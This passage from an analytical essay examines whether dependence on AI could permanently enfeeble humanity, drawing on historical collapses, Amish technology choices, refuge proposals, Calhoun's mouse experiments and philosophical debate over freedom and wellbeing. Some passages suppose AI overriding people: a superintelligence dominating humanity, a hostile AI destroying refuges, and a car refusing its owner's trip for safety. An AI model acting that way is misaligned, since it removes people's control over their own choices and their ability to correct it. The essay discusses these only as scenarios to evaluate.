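| Case | Did local people know another way? | Did outsiders still have what was lost? | How long did recovery take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain after Rome | Partly: they could build in timber and shape pots by hand | Yes, in Gaul and Italy | Two to three centuries for coins, masonry and wheel-made pots |
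| Cuba in the 1990s | Yes | Yes | About ten years |
| North Korea in the 1990s | Yes, but it could not feed everyone | Yes, and they sent food | The famine eased after about four years, with foreign aid |
| Spain and Portugal in 2025 | The operators knew how to restart the grid | Yes, in France and Morocco | 12 to 16 hours |
| Italy without ChatGPT in 2023 | Yes | Yes, and other AI tools remained available | The ban ended after four weeks |

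After global enfeeblement, the answer in both middle columns would be no. The recoveries in the last column are therefore poor evidence that humanity could recover, and no evidence that it couldn't, because none of these societies had to try without help.

These cases also differ from enfeeblement in the order of the losses. Cubans lost their fuel while they still knew how to farm, and Italian programmers lost ChatGPT while they could still program. In enfeeblement, people would lose their skills first, over decades in which the technology kept working, and a cut-off might come much later or never. The hunger in Cuba and North Korea is evidence only about what could happen if the machines stopped.

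Britain after Rome is the partial exception because, according to Ward-Perkins, many local skills had already faded before the Roman economy failed. It also had the slowest recovery. But Britain lost its government, currency and army in the same generation, and migrants and new kingdoms changed it further, so nobody can tell how much of the delay came from lost skills.

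## Could communities that refuse technology preserve what others forget?

If some people never came to depend on AI, they could give an enfeebled society the kind of outside help that earlier societies relied on. More than 400,000 Amish in North America travel by horse and buggy, and most do without grid electricity at home. If they still knew how to farm, build and repair after everyone else had forgotten, humanity as a whole would not have lost those skills, and the fourth premise would be false. The survivors on the surface in Forster's "The Machine Stops" are a fictional example of such a group.

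How far this objection succeeds depends on which skills such holdouts keep.

### How an Amish congregation decides

The Amish are a Christian group that began in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that there were 421,200 Amish adults and children in June 2026, almost 60 per cent of them in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Indiana. The college says they reject televisions and personal computers but readily buy gas grills, shop tools and some farm equipment. The sociologist Donald Kraybill describes them as "negotiating with modernity", a phrase that the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way* also uses.

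Each congregation, or church district, has a few dozen households and its own rules, the Ordnung, which members almost always pass on by word of mouth. Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* explains that members review these rules twice a year, before communion. Every baptized man and woman has an equal vote. A bishop can delay a decision but cannot make it for the congregation. Anyone who wants a change has to make the case for it. But the rules don't cover everything, so people often try a device for months or years before the district accepts it or asks them to give it up.

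Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s. In 1910, after gossip on the lines had caused a series of quarrels, the community disconnected them. Families later put up shared telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes, where they could make necessary calls without having a telephone at home. A century later, some districts did much the same with mobile phones. Amish builders had begun to carry them in the 1990s, but objections grew once the phones could connect to the internet. Nolt visited districts whose members had traded their mobile phones for a wireless box that connects to an ordinary handset and cannot send texts or open web pages.

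The Amish have more than once given up a convenient technology years after adopting it. They could do so partly because a district's decision binds all its members, so a family that disconnects its telephone doesn't fall behind its Amish neighbours.

Communities that refuse technology still have to compete with everyone else. CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish* explains that Amish shops could not keep up as carpentry industrialized, and their owners gradually introduced power tools so that members would not have to look for work far from the community. The tools run on compressed air, and a minister quoted by Peaceful Societies pointed out that no Amish person had yet worked out how to run a television on it. The Technium describes a workshop where a diesel engine drives a compressor that fills a large tank, and pipes carry the air to every machine.

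Wetmore (2007), in *Amish Technology*, argues that the Amish choose technologies that reinforce their values, such as humility and equality. Self-sufficiency is not their aim. Nolt says their greatest fear about technology is that it will make individuals independent of one another. An Amish man may hire a driver but not own a car, because hiring keeps him dependent on another person. A diesel compressor is acceptable even though nobody in the settlement could refine diesel. The Amish have kept many old skills, but largely as a side effect of protecting their communities, and a district could vote to drop one if its community life did not suffer.

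### What they make and what they buy

| Need | What the Amish can largely do themselves | What they get from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Farm with horses, raise livestock, preserve food | Steel implements, fuel, veterinary medicines |
| Buildings and tools | Saw timber, build barns, make furniture and buggies, adapt machines | Steel, glass, engines, diesel |
| Health | Nurse the sick, deliver many babies at home | Hospitals, surgery, antibiotics |
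| Transport | Breed and train horses | Paved roads, hired cars and vans |
| Order and defence | Settle disputes within the church | Land titles, courts, police, armed forces |

Some of these gaps would matter less than others. Amish smiths could work scrap metal for generations if the steel mills closed, but antibiotics can't be made from salvaged materials. Defence would also be a serious gap, because the Amish refuse on principle to use force.

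A smaller share of the Amish now farm. Kelly (2010) reports in *Lessons of Amish Hackers* that there are more Amish men than farms, so many work in small factories and ride there in hired vans. The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes one settlement where about 100 crews leave every day for construction jobs. An Amish roofer who buys his groceries may not have kept his grandfather's farming skills, even if he still drives a buggy.

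Of the three abilities that enfeeblement would destroy, the Amish have best preserved steering, at least within their own communities. They decide what a technology is for, and their decisions take effect. They could sustain a rural society, at a lower standard of living than they have now. They understand horses, timber, diesel engines and compressed air very well, but their schooling usually ends after the eighth grade, at about 14, and few of them could explain how a power grid stays balanced or how to make a vaccine.

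### Hutterites and isolated peoples

The Hutterites, who come from the same religious movement as the Amish, live in colonies of roughly 100 people on the plains of Canada and the northern United States. They hold their property in common and limit television and the internet, but they farm with the largest modern tractors and often automate their barns. A Hutterite mechanic probably knows more about current machinery than an Amish one, and would be more useful to anyone who still had fuel and spare parts. Without those, a Hutterite colony would be in trouble sooner than an Amish community. It might also buy AI-run tractors as readily as any other large farm. A group can therefore live apart from the surrounding society for centuries and still share that society's dependence on machines.

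The Sentinelese, who live on a small island in the Indian Ocean and drive visitors away, are far more independent. They hunt, fish and gather, and the only industrial product they are known to use much is metal salvaged from shipwrecks. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) cites an estimate of more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples worldwide. A global breakdown of AI would hardly affect these peoples. However, they have little resistance to common diseases, so they could die from the contact needed to teach outsiders their skills.

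Surviving hunter-gatherers might also never build an industrial society. Beckstead mentions the economic historian Joel Mokyr's argument that industry depended on a particular set of cultural practices in Europe and might not have arisen anywhere without them. If Mokyr is right, their survival would save the species but might not restore its technology.

### What a refuge needs

A refuge is a group or place that keeps people and know-how safe so that survivors could rebuild civilization after a disaster. The Amish and the Sentinelese are unintentional refuges, and several researchers have considered building refuges deliberately.

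Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, assumes humanity could recover from 100 people living close together, since groups of about 70 seem to have settled both Polynesia and the Americas. But 100 people could not run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one, because they would be too few to specialize. Hanson expects they would have to start by hunting and gathering, and that their descendants could return to today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. He therefore suggests filling refuges with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who could take turns in the refuge and otherwise practise their way of life in a protected region.

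Jebari (2015), in *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy*, proposes underground shelters with about 150 people each, few enough for everyone to know each other. People would live there at all times, because late arrivals could bring in a disease with a long incubation period. The shelters would grow their own food and store tools for restarting industry. Jebari considers these tools essential because, like Dartnell, he thinks a shortage of easily extracted fuel would hinder recovery. Hanson thinks the shortage would probably matter little, since past growth has not depended much on natural resources. But his evidence comes from societies that had some fuel within reach, so it is weaker evidence about a society starting again without any.

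Jebari's method of recruitment would fail in an enfeebled society. He would draft most residents at random for about a year, as courts draft jurors, and add a small crew of engineers, doctors and gardeners. The draft would produce 150 people who could not feed themselves, and there would be no engineers to add. Hanson's rotation would work better because it keeps people in practice. Even a large community would need something like it. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* lists lost know-how among the reasons a small society could collapse even with enough people to produce what it needs. The Inughuit faced this danger when they lost the kayak.

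Beckstead doubts that purpose-built refuges would add much. He argues that many farmers, hunters and survivalists would survive most catastrophes anyway, so people in refuges would have only a small share of the remaining skills. That argument would not hold under enfeeblement, because hardly anyone outside the refuges would have the skills. Beckstead also sets aside slow cultural changes, where he expects refuges to be of limited use, and says that a hostile, runaway AI could probably destroy any refuge. He seems right about the AI. His view of slow cultural change is less convincing for enfeeblement, since a group that still practised a forgotten skill would have what everyone else lacked.

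The Amish would make a poor refuge in one respect, because Hanson recommends that refuges be isolated, well defended or secret, and the Amish are none of these. There are about 800 other Americans for every Amish person, and many of them live within a day's walk of an Amish farm. If food deliveries stopped across the United States, Amish farmers might be willing to teach newcomers to farm, but the newcomers would need seed, land and trained horses before the next harvest, and a mare has only one foal a year.

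### Could the Amish grow numerous enough?

Communities that refuse technology may not stay small. Elizabethtown College says that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. At that rate, 400,000 people would become 12.8 million in a century, more than the present population of Sweden.

The college's own figures suggest slower growth. The population rose by 32 per cent between 2017 and 2026, which implies that it would double about every 22 years and reach about 9 million after a century. In the latest year it rose by only 2.5 per cent. At that rate it would double every 28 years and reach about 4.7 million after a century. One year's estimate is weak evidence of a slowdown, especially since the number of church districts rose by 5.5 per cent that year.

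Growth depends mainly on how many children couples have and how many of those children stay. Elizabethtown College reports an average of five or more children, with at least 85 per cent joining the church as adults. If everyone who stays marries within the church, each generation is larger than the last by a factor of:

children per couple × share who stay ÷ 2

With five children and 85 per cent retention, the factor is about 2.1. The table starts with 400,000 people and assumes four generations in a century.

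| Children per couple | Share who stay | Growth factor per generation | Population after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 2.13 | 8.2 million |
| 5 | 60% | 1.50 | 2.0 million |
| 3 | 85% | 1.28 | 1.1 million |
| 3 | 60% | 0.90 | 260,000 |

Family size and retention could both fall. Hutterite women had about ten children on average in the mid-twentieth century. By the end of the century, family size had roughly halved, although the colonies remained as devout and separate as before. AI could lower retention. Today, a young person who leaves the Amish has to earn a living with eight years of schooling. If machines did the work and the state paid everyone an income, leaving would be much easier. Some outsiders might want to join for the sense of purpose, but so far very few have.

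Land could become too expensive, though it would probably not run out. If 12.8 million people lived in households of seven, each with a 25-hectare farm, they would need about 46 million hectares, or about 30 per cent of the cropland in the United States. They would have to buy it from owners who farmed with far more productive machines. The Amish already look for cheaper land, and they founded 43 new settlements in the past year. Those who cannot find a farm take other work, so rapid growth may reduce the share who can farm.

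The hardest assumption to check is that the surrounding state will keep tolerating these communities. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* notes that American law exempts the Amish from conscription, Social Security and the requirement to attend school until the age of sixteen. Governments have been harsher in the past. In 1918, two Hutterite men died after the United States imprisoned them for refusing military service, and most colonies then moved to Canada. Alberta restricted how much land Hutterites could buy from the 1940s until the early 1970s. A group of 12 million that paid no Social Security taxes and refused to fight would attract more attention than one of 400,000. If AI-run businesses outbid people for land, as in the severe version of gradual disempowerment, the Amish would be among the first to suffer.

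### How much the holdouts could save

The objection succeeds for human survival. If AI systems simply stopped, the isolated peoples, the Amish and hundreds of millions of other small farmers would not all die. Hanson's minimum for human survival is only 100 people. Extinction would require a further cause, such as a hostile AI or a ruined environment.

Pre-industrial self-sufficiency would probably survive. Most of the world's small farmers use simple methods because they are poor, and they or their children may well abandon those methods when they can afford to. The Amish, by contrast, refuse some technology on principle and have kept refusing it as they grew richer. If outside supplies stopped, they would need years to replace their fuel, medicines and factory-made parts, and some settlements would fail, but they would start with horses, workshops and people who know how to use them.

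The objection mostly fails for industrial civilization, because none of these groups keeps the knowledge of how to make chips, run grids or produce antibiotics. Even 12.8 million Amish, though numerous enough to specialize, would lack the industrial knowledge to build on. Whole countries come closer to being able to sustain an industrial society. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which places could best withstand a global catastrophe, finds that remote islands tend to lack industry. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands could maintain traditional ways of life but could not sustain an industrial society without trade. Australia does best across the scenarios, but it would also need trade.

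Humanity might still rebuild industry from a low base, and a delay of 20,000 years would not count as an existential catastrophe if recovery followed. But this is possible only if the machines have stopped. If they are still running, they occupy the land, mines and markets that a recovering society would need. The Amish could keep governing their own settlements, but that would not give humanity any say over the rest of the world.

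## Do the mouse utopia experiments tell us anything about humans?

People who fear that comfort makes a society helpless often cite an experiment on mice. In 1968, the American ecologist John B. Calhoun put eight mice in a pen with unlimited food and no predators. They multiplied to about 2,200, stopped raising young and died out. In the usual telling, the mice had everything they needed, lost their social skills and went extinct without any outside cause. If that were correct and applied to people, it would be evidence for the decline Wells imagined in *The Time Machine*.

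### What happened in Universe 25

Calhoun, who worked at the National Institute of Mental Health in Maryland, was already famous for a 1962 article in *Scientific American* about crowded rats. Some of these rats became so used to eating with others that they crowded around certain feeders. Calhoun called the result a "behavioral sink". The historians Ramsden and Adams (2008) report in *Escaping the Laboratory* that about 80 per cent of infant rats died in severely crowded pens without a sink, and 96 per cent in pens with one. Calhoun could prevent the sink by changing how he fed the rats.

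Calhoun called his most famous mouse pen Universe 25. *Death Squared* (Calhoun, 1973) describes it as a square metal enclosure 2.57 metres wide, with walls too high for the mice to climb over. It had 256 nest boxes, enough for 3,840 mice, and enough feeding space for 9,500. He started with four pairs.

| Days since the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 104 | The founders adjusted to each other and had no litters |
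| 104 to 315 | The population doubled about every 55 days, to 620 |
| 315 to 560 | It doubled only about every 145 days and peaked at about 2,200 |
| 560 to 920 | Deaths outnumbered births, and no mouse born after day 600 survived |
| After about 920 | No female conceived again |

By day 315, the colony had 150 adults in 14 social groups, along with 470 younger mice. Many of these young would have died or moved away in the wild, but here they stayed and fought older mice for places in the social groups. Males who lost gathered in the middle of the floor and barely moved, except when one of them suddenly attacked the rest. The dominant males gradually stopped defending their territory, so nursing mothers had to fight off intruders. The mothers also attacked their own young and drove them out before they were weaned.

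Mice that grew up in these conditions never learned to court, fight or raise young. Calhoun called the males "the beautiful ones" because they stayed out of fights and had no scars. They ate, drank, slept and groomed themselves. The females hardly bred. In a smaller pen he ran at the same time, Calhoun examined 148 females at an age when most would normally have had at least five litters, and only 18 per cent had ever conceived. His colleague Halsey Marsden moved some of the crowded mice to nearly empty pens, but they still did not form a normal society and showed little interest in mating, even with partners from uncrowded colonies.

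Calhoun blamed a shortage of social roles, not laziness brought on by an easy life. So few mice died young that there were far more adults than roles for them to fill, and the resulting conflict ruined the upbringing of the next generation. He saw "no logical reason" why something comparable could not drive humans to extinction, though he expected people to lose the ability to create and use ideas. He came closer to the popular version of the story in a 1971 interview that Ramsden and Adams quote: "If we try to make everyone totally happy, we'll destroy mankind."

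### Was it a utopia?

At the peak, each mouse had about 30 square centimetres of floor, roughly two-thirds of the area of a credit card. The mice could also use the walls and the nest boxes. About a fifth of the boxes were usually empty, so the mice had not run out of shelter, but they could not get away from one another. Calhoun said that wild animals that lose a contest for territory usually leave and often die elsewhere. He designed the pen to prevent this because he counted emigration as a cause of death.

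Calhoun also used BALB/c mice, a strain so inbred that its members are almost genetically identical. This limits how widely the result applies, because the experiment tested only one genetic type of mouse. But inbreeding is a poor explanation for the decline, since the founders were already about as inbred as their descendants.

Part of the harm in some of the earlier rat studies may have come from the food. Calhoun (1973), in *From Mice to Men*, reports that the rats' diet had contained four times the normal amount of vitamin A, because manufacturers had increased it without his knowledge. When he later compared this diet with a normal one in severely crowded pens, rats on the normal diet raised 54 per cent of their young to weaning, and those on the high-vitamin diet raised 24 per cent.

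### Has anyone repeated it?

Universe 25 was a single pen. Calhoun had run similar experiments for decades, but a shortage of laboratory space had always forced him to stop early. The Scientist reports that Universe 25 was the first he ran to completion, although he published *Death Squared* before it ended. In June 1972, 122 mice were still alive, and he calculated that the last male would die in May 1973.

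In *Mouse Utopia*, an online review of the evidence, the pseudonymous writer Gwern found only two partial replications by other researchers, and neither ended in extinction. In 1966, Kessler started two colonies with a mixture of four strains. The mice became so crowded that each had less than 20 square centimetres. Fewer females became pregnant and many infants died, but both populations levelled off and stayed healthy overall. Unlike Marsden's mice, those that Kessler moved to less crowded pens behaved normally again and could breed.

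In 1971, Hammock used another strain of mice. A pilot colony showed some of the abnormal behaviour that Calhoun had described and may have begun to decline. But in the main experiment the population stopped growing while there was still plenty of room, and it recovered each time Hammock removed some mice.

Calhoun had seen a rat population regulate its own size. In 1947, he released five pregnant rats into a quarter-acre outdoor pen that he thought could hold 5,000. Ramsden and Adams report that the population settled at about 150 and never exceeded 200 in two years.

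*Mouse Utopia* also suggests that disease could have made the mice sterile, but it goes too far in saying that Calhoun did nothing to prevent or check for disease. He obtained his mice from a colony with strict precautions against epidemics, and he tested for bacteria when the pen was most crowded, though these tests would not have detected a virus. He could have learned more by giving newborn pups from Universe 25 to healthy foster mothers. If the pups had grown up normally, the likely cause of the trouble would have been how mice were raised in Universe 25. If not, he could have looked for an infection or a genetic fault.

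### Did abundance or crowding do the damage?

Abundance by itself does not destroy the ability of mice to breed. Breeders have kept BALB/c mice, the strain Calhoun used, with plentiful food and no predators since the 1920s. They prevent crowding by moving the young to new cages before the old ones fill up, and the strain is still one of the most widely used in research.

Kessler's results also suggest that crowding was to blame, since the mice recovered when they had more room rather than less food. In Calhoun's rat pens, a different feeding method reduced unwanted contact and saved some of the young, although food remained plentiful.

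Abundance contributed indirectly to the collapse of Universe 25 by letting the population grow until the pen was overcrowded. But as countries have become richer, couples have mostly had fewer children. AI could provide for everyone's needs without causing the overcrowding that led to the collapse.

### Do crowded people behave like crowded mice?

When Calhoun presented his results in London, the meeting's chair, the anatomist J. Z. Young, warned him to be very careful about applying them to humans. Calhoun replied in *From Mice to Men* that scientists should assume a process found in one species applies to all until someone shows otherwise. In the same lecture, he argued that Protestant churches near Washington drew members from the surrounding area in the same mathematical pattern that mice follow when they range from their nests. Even if the pattern is real, the example shows that he needed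 little similarity to compare mice with humans.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, encouraged the psychologist Jonathan Freedman to test how crowding affects people. Ramsden's *From Rodent Utopia to Urban Hell* describes how Freedman had groups of the same size do tasks in rooms of different sizes. People in the small rooms did about as well as people in the large ones and showed few signs of the disturbances that Calhoun had seen.

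One limit of these experiments is that the participants knew they would soon go home, whereas Calhoun's mice spent their whole lives in the pen. Another is that Freedman changed the amount of space but not the number of people. Minnesota State's *Crowding*, a textbook chapter, notes that adding more people to a room of fixed size does tend to have bad effects, including aggression. That fits Calhoun's idea that the harm comes from too many unwanted encounters.

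Some studies of cities found more social problems in crowded areas, others found no connection, and a few found fewer problems. These studies are hard to interpret because poor families often live in crowded homes and have other troubles too. Walden and Forsyth note in *Close Encounters of the Stressful Kind* that later research did not reliably link density to harm, so psychologists looked for other definitions of crowding.

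Calhoun predicted that crowding would raise human birth rates, although some people now use Universe 25 to explain why they are falling. He thought crowded people would lose the capacity to understand why they should limit their families, and he cited a study of Chicago that had found higher fertility in crowded areas. Density is also a poor explanation for low birth rates, because fertility is very low both in Hong Kong, one of the most crowded places on Earth, and in Finland, one of the most sparsely populated countries in Europe. Most people who have few children still know how to court and care for a baby, but they use contraception or marry late.

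### A story for each generation's fears

In the 1960s and 1970s, readers connected Calhoun's work with urban riots, crime and tower blocks, and, according to the National Library of Medicine (2017), with fears of overpopulation and nuclear war. In 1968, the journalist Tom Wolfe described New Yorkers as if they were Calhoun's rats. Alan Grant, who co-wrote many stories about the British comic character Judge Dredd, later named the experiments as a direct influence on his work. Calhoun encouraged such comparisons by calling some of his animals "juvenile delinquents" and "social drinkers".

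Ramsden and Adams show that these retellings left out most of what Calhoun hoped to achieve. He thought population growth had driven human invention, and he spent much of his later career trying to design pens in which rodents could live close together peacefully, though few journalists reported this work. He was especially encouraged when a group of low-ranking rats, partly cut off from the others, began to pack the earth from their burrows into balls and roll them out, which he compared to the invention of the wheel.

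Calhoun's experiments were once as well known as the Stanford prison experiment, according to an Inside Higher Ed review of Adams and Ramsden's later book *Rat City* (2024). More recent writers have used Universe 25 to warn about inequality, on the theory that aggressive males kept the best spaces for themselves. Each of these readings emphasizes a different part of what happened. The experiment cannot show which is correct, because Calhoun changed many conditions at once and had no comparison pen that differed in only one.

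Calhoun's own forecasts for humanity also give little reason for confidence. He adopted a calculation by Heinz von Foerster, a founder of cybernetics, in which the world's population would become infinite in the autumn of 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades.

### Did the mice decline because natural selection had weakened?

*The demise of 'Mouse Utopia' reinterpreted as mutation accumulation* (2014), a blog post, presents Michael A. Woodley's theory that harmful mutations built up in Universe 25 until the mice could no longer behave normally. Predators, hunger and disease usually kill many animals with such mutations, but the mice didn't face these dangers. A mutation in one mouse might also harm others, for example if a mother who carried it neglected her healthy pups.

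There was too little time for new mutations to have caused the fall in breeding. A mouse needs about ten weeks to grow up and have a litter. The last surviving mice were born about 500 days after the first litters, so at most seven generations had passed, and probably only four or five. To reduce breeding by 90 per cent in seven generations, new mutations would have to reduce it by 28 per cent each generation. Population growth had already slowed sharply by day 315, after no more than about three generations. By contrast, researchers who study the build-up of mutations breed small lines of animals for many generations, as *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation* explains.

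Natural selection probably had not stopped either. Many pups in Universe 25 died before weaning, and some males never mated. Kessler's colonies also had plenty of food, yet the proportions of different coat colours changed in the same way in both pens. This suggests that some types of mice were leaving more descendants than others.

Distillations, a magazine about the history of science, compares the theory to the eugenics movement and describes how agitators use it to attack women who choose not to have children. Neither point makes the theory false, but its supporters still need to explain how mutations could act so quickly. In humans, seven generations take nearly two centuries, far longer than it takes to lose a skill.

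### What the mice add to the case for enfeeblement

The experiments provide no evidence for the first premise of the enfeeblement argument, because no machine did the mice's work. The mice still had to find mates, defend nests and feed their young. The experiments are most relevant to the second premise, which concerns abilities that one generation fails to pass on to the next. But the young mice in Universe 25 did not get a normal upbringing because adults attacked them and drove them away, whereas people in an enfeebled society would stop learning because they no longer needed to.

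Marsden's transfers offer some support for the third premise, since the mice did not recover when they had more room. But Kessler's mice did recover, and so did some monkeys in a study that Calhoun cited. The psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues had raised these monkeys alone, which left them unable to behave normally with others. The isolated monkeys regained much of their normal behaviour after spending time with younger ones that had grown up with other monkeys.

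Universe 25 is therefore almost no evidence that abundance would enfeeble humanity. It does raise the narrower question of whether children who grow up without capable adults around them can still become capable themselves later. Studies of neglected children who moved to good homes provide much better evidence on that question than experiments on mice.

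## Would comfortable, permanent dependence be an existential catastrophe?

Suppose the first four premises are true. People everywhere have delegated almost all their work and judgment to AI systems, and nobody can do the old work or relearn it. Suppose also that these systems are benign and never break down. Ten billion people live long, healthy and pleasant lives, and their descendants will do the same for as long as Earth can support them. The fifth premise is that this state destroys most of humanity's potential for a good future, but whether it does depends on what makes a future good.

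### Whose potential, and for what?

Humanity's "potential" can mean at least three things. It might be what human beings can achieve themselves, such as scientific discoveries, works of art and self-government. It might be how well human lives can go. Or it might be all the good that humanity and its successors, including AI, could bring about.

If humanity's potential means human achievement, comfortable dependence would destroy much of it almost by definition. If it means human welfare, the answer depends on what makes a life go well. If it means value created by anyone, the answer depends mostly on what AI systems do.

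Bostrom's 2013 paper describes a type of flawed realization called "unconsummated realization", in which a technologically mature civilization achieves only a small fraction of the value it could have. His example is a future that belongs to machines without consciousness. Comfortable dependence could qualify because something important is missing from people's lives, or because there are too few lives. A civilization that settled other stars might support vastly more than ten billion people, so someone who adds up happiness across all lives could call a future of ten billion dependent people on Earth a catastrophe even if everyone were blissful. That objection is about the number of people rather than their dependence, so it would apply equally to ten billion skilled, independent people who stayed on Earth.

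Ord describes lost potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". According to the EA Forum's *Dystopia*, he divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an "undesired" dystopia, some people want an "enforced" one, and most want a "desired" one. If comfortable dependence is a dystopia, it is a desired one.

Ord's category shows that a future can be terrible even if its inhabitants like it. His examples include a world where some people suffer a grave injustice that is never recognized, and one where people replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, leaving nobody to enjoy anything. Comfortable dependence involves neither problem, so its critics need a further argument.

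### Pets with kind owners

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told *Life* magazine that once computers had control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that being kept this way would be a disaster even if the owners were kind.

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom as non-domination. One agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time.

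Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and then carries it out. Democratic governments also interfere in people's lives, but citizens can contest their decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow them. Sparrow argues that people could not overthrow a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and that it could harm them even if that was never its goal. They would be free only if the machine could not act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build one like that. He also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, whereas people in a machine's power would have good reason to flatter it.

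Dependence makes the problem worse, because people who would starve without AI cannot credibly threaten to shut it down. But by Sparrow's argument, even a skilled and self-sufficient humanity would be dominated if it shared the planet with a superintelligence that could overrule it.

Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that the same reasoning gives people grounds to hope that God does not exist. A perfectly good and all-powerful being could also interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow it. Luck concludes that anyone who would welcome such a being must reject part of Sparrow's argument. But not everyone would welcome one. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God.

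Luck's other main argument is secular. He imagines a decadent humanity that decides to attack any alien civilization that might threaten its luxury. An AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen, while one that dominated people could stop them. He therefore thinks people should want "optimal" freedom, which leaves a good agent able to intervene when it is right to do so. He compares this to parenthood, citing the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument that children would lose care and intimacy if parents had no power to dominate them.

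The alien example justifies a power to prevent atrocities, but not machines that manage everything from diets to elections. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

Even if Sparrow is right that the dependants are unfree, it doesn't follow that most of the future's value is lost. Many people in the past lived under a master, such as serfs, or wives under their husbands' legal control. They suffered a serious injustice, but few historians would say their lives had little or no value. Sparrow also allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, so he does not treat freedom as more important than everything else.

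Krook comes closer to doing so, since he assumes that no reward can adequately compensate for lost autonomy. He compares contented users of AI to the "happy slaves" whom defenders of American slavery, such as George Fitzhugh, claimed to see. Krook answers Fitzhugh by quoting Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's testimony is strong evidence that Fitzhugh was wrong about the slaves' feelings, but it does not show that real happiness would be worthless to people who lacked autonomy.

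Krook's other main example is the singer Britney Spears. For 13 years, her father had legal control of her money, work and daily schedule, even though she was still giving complicated performances. In 2021 she told a judge that she wanted her life back. Her case shows how painful guardianship can be for a capable person who wants to be free. But the comfortable dependants can't run their society, and they aren't unhappy with their position.

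Taken literally, Krook's assumption also rules out trade-offs that many people would accept. He cites an analysis of insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. He also imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party in dangerous weather. The owner might be furious, but a voter could reasonably accept some refused trips in return for far fewer deaths. If autonomy can be weighed against safety, it can also be weighed against happiness.

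### Achievement and the experience machine

In philosophy, perfectionists think that a good life consists largely in developing and using human abilities, a view Thomas Hurka defended in *Perfectionism* (1993). A related view gives special value to achievement. In a 2015 book, the philosopher Gwen Bradford analyses an achievement as something difficult that a person brings about competently. If an AI gave a chemist a complete theory of some reaction, she would gain knowledge without achieving anything.

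These views support the fifth premise more directly than non-domination does, because they treat a loss of ability as bad in itself. The size of the loss is harder to judge. Enfeebled people would lack the skills that keep a civilization going, but they could still master difficult activities such as playing the violin, climbing mountains, writing poems and competing at chess. They could no longer cure a disease or design a fair legal system, so people who value achievements mainly for their results would see an enormous loss. But most people alive today will never cure a disease either. They would lose something more modest, the satisfaction of doing a useful job well and being needed for it.

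Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is probably the best-known argument that feeling happy is not enough. A person floats in a tank while a machine stimulates their brain so that they believe they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality.

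The comfortable dependants are only partly like the people in Nozick's tank. Their friends are real, and nobody deceives them about the world. They lack the chance to do certain important things, but they can still be kind, brave or funny. Nozick's argument is therefore a reason not to judge their lives by pleasure alone, but it is weak evidence that those lives are mostly worthless.

People's reactions to the machine may also reflect attachment to whatever life they know. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, or said they were rich artists in Monaco, only about half chose to leave. If familiarity has this much influence, neither a present-day reader's horror at dependence nor the dependants' contentment with it is reliable evidence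 of whether it is good or bad.

### Moral mistakes that nobody can correct

Bostrom's argument for preserving humanity's ability to recognize value does not depend on a particular theory of a good life. Suppose British merchants and landowners in 1700 had built an AI that gave them exactly what they wanted. It might have kept the slave trade running forever. In reality, campaigners and rebellious slaves challenged the trade, many people changed their minds, and Parliament had the power to abolish it. An enfeebled humanity might be unable to end an injustice of its own, whose victims could be animals, or AI systems if they can suffer. That would be what Ord calls a desired dystopia.

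A benign AI might prevent this, depending on what "benign" means. An AI that satisfied people's existing wishes would preserve their moral mistakes, but one that reasoned about ethics better than people do might discover those mistakes and persuade people to change. Civilization as a whole could then still correct itself, although people who depended on the AI could not check whether its moral reasoning was sound.

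The argument establishes only a risk of loss, because the dependants' values might happen to be right. Greaves explores definitions of existential catastrophe based on expected value, and under these, permanent dependence could count as a catastrophe because of that risk alone, if the risk made the future's expected value much lower.

Enfeeblement threatens moral progress much more when people depend on machines for judgment than when they depend on them for electricity. A society that had forgotten how to build electrical transformers could still debate its treatment of animals and change its laws, provided that people understood the issues and their decisions took effect.

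### A good life without being needed

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. On this view, dependence harms people only if it makes them less happy. On preference theories, a life goes well when people get what they want, so dependence doesn't harm people who want the lives they have.

Critics of preference theories reply that people adapt their wishes to their circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen has pointed out that people who have been poor for a long time may learn to want very little. Similarly, the dependants might not want skills because they have never seen anyone use them. Some preference theorists therefore count only what people would want if they were well informed. Nobody knows what well-informed dependants would choose. Some might envy their ancestors' usefulness, while others might be relieved to avoid work such as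 coal mining.

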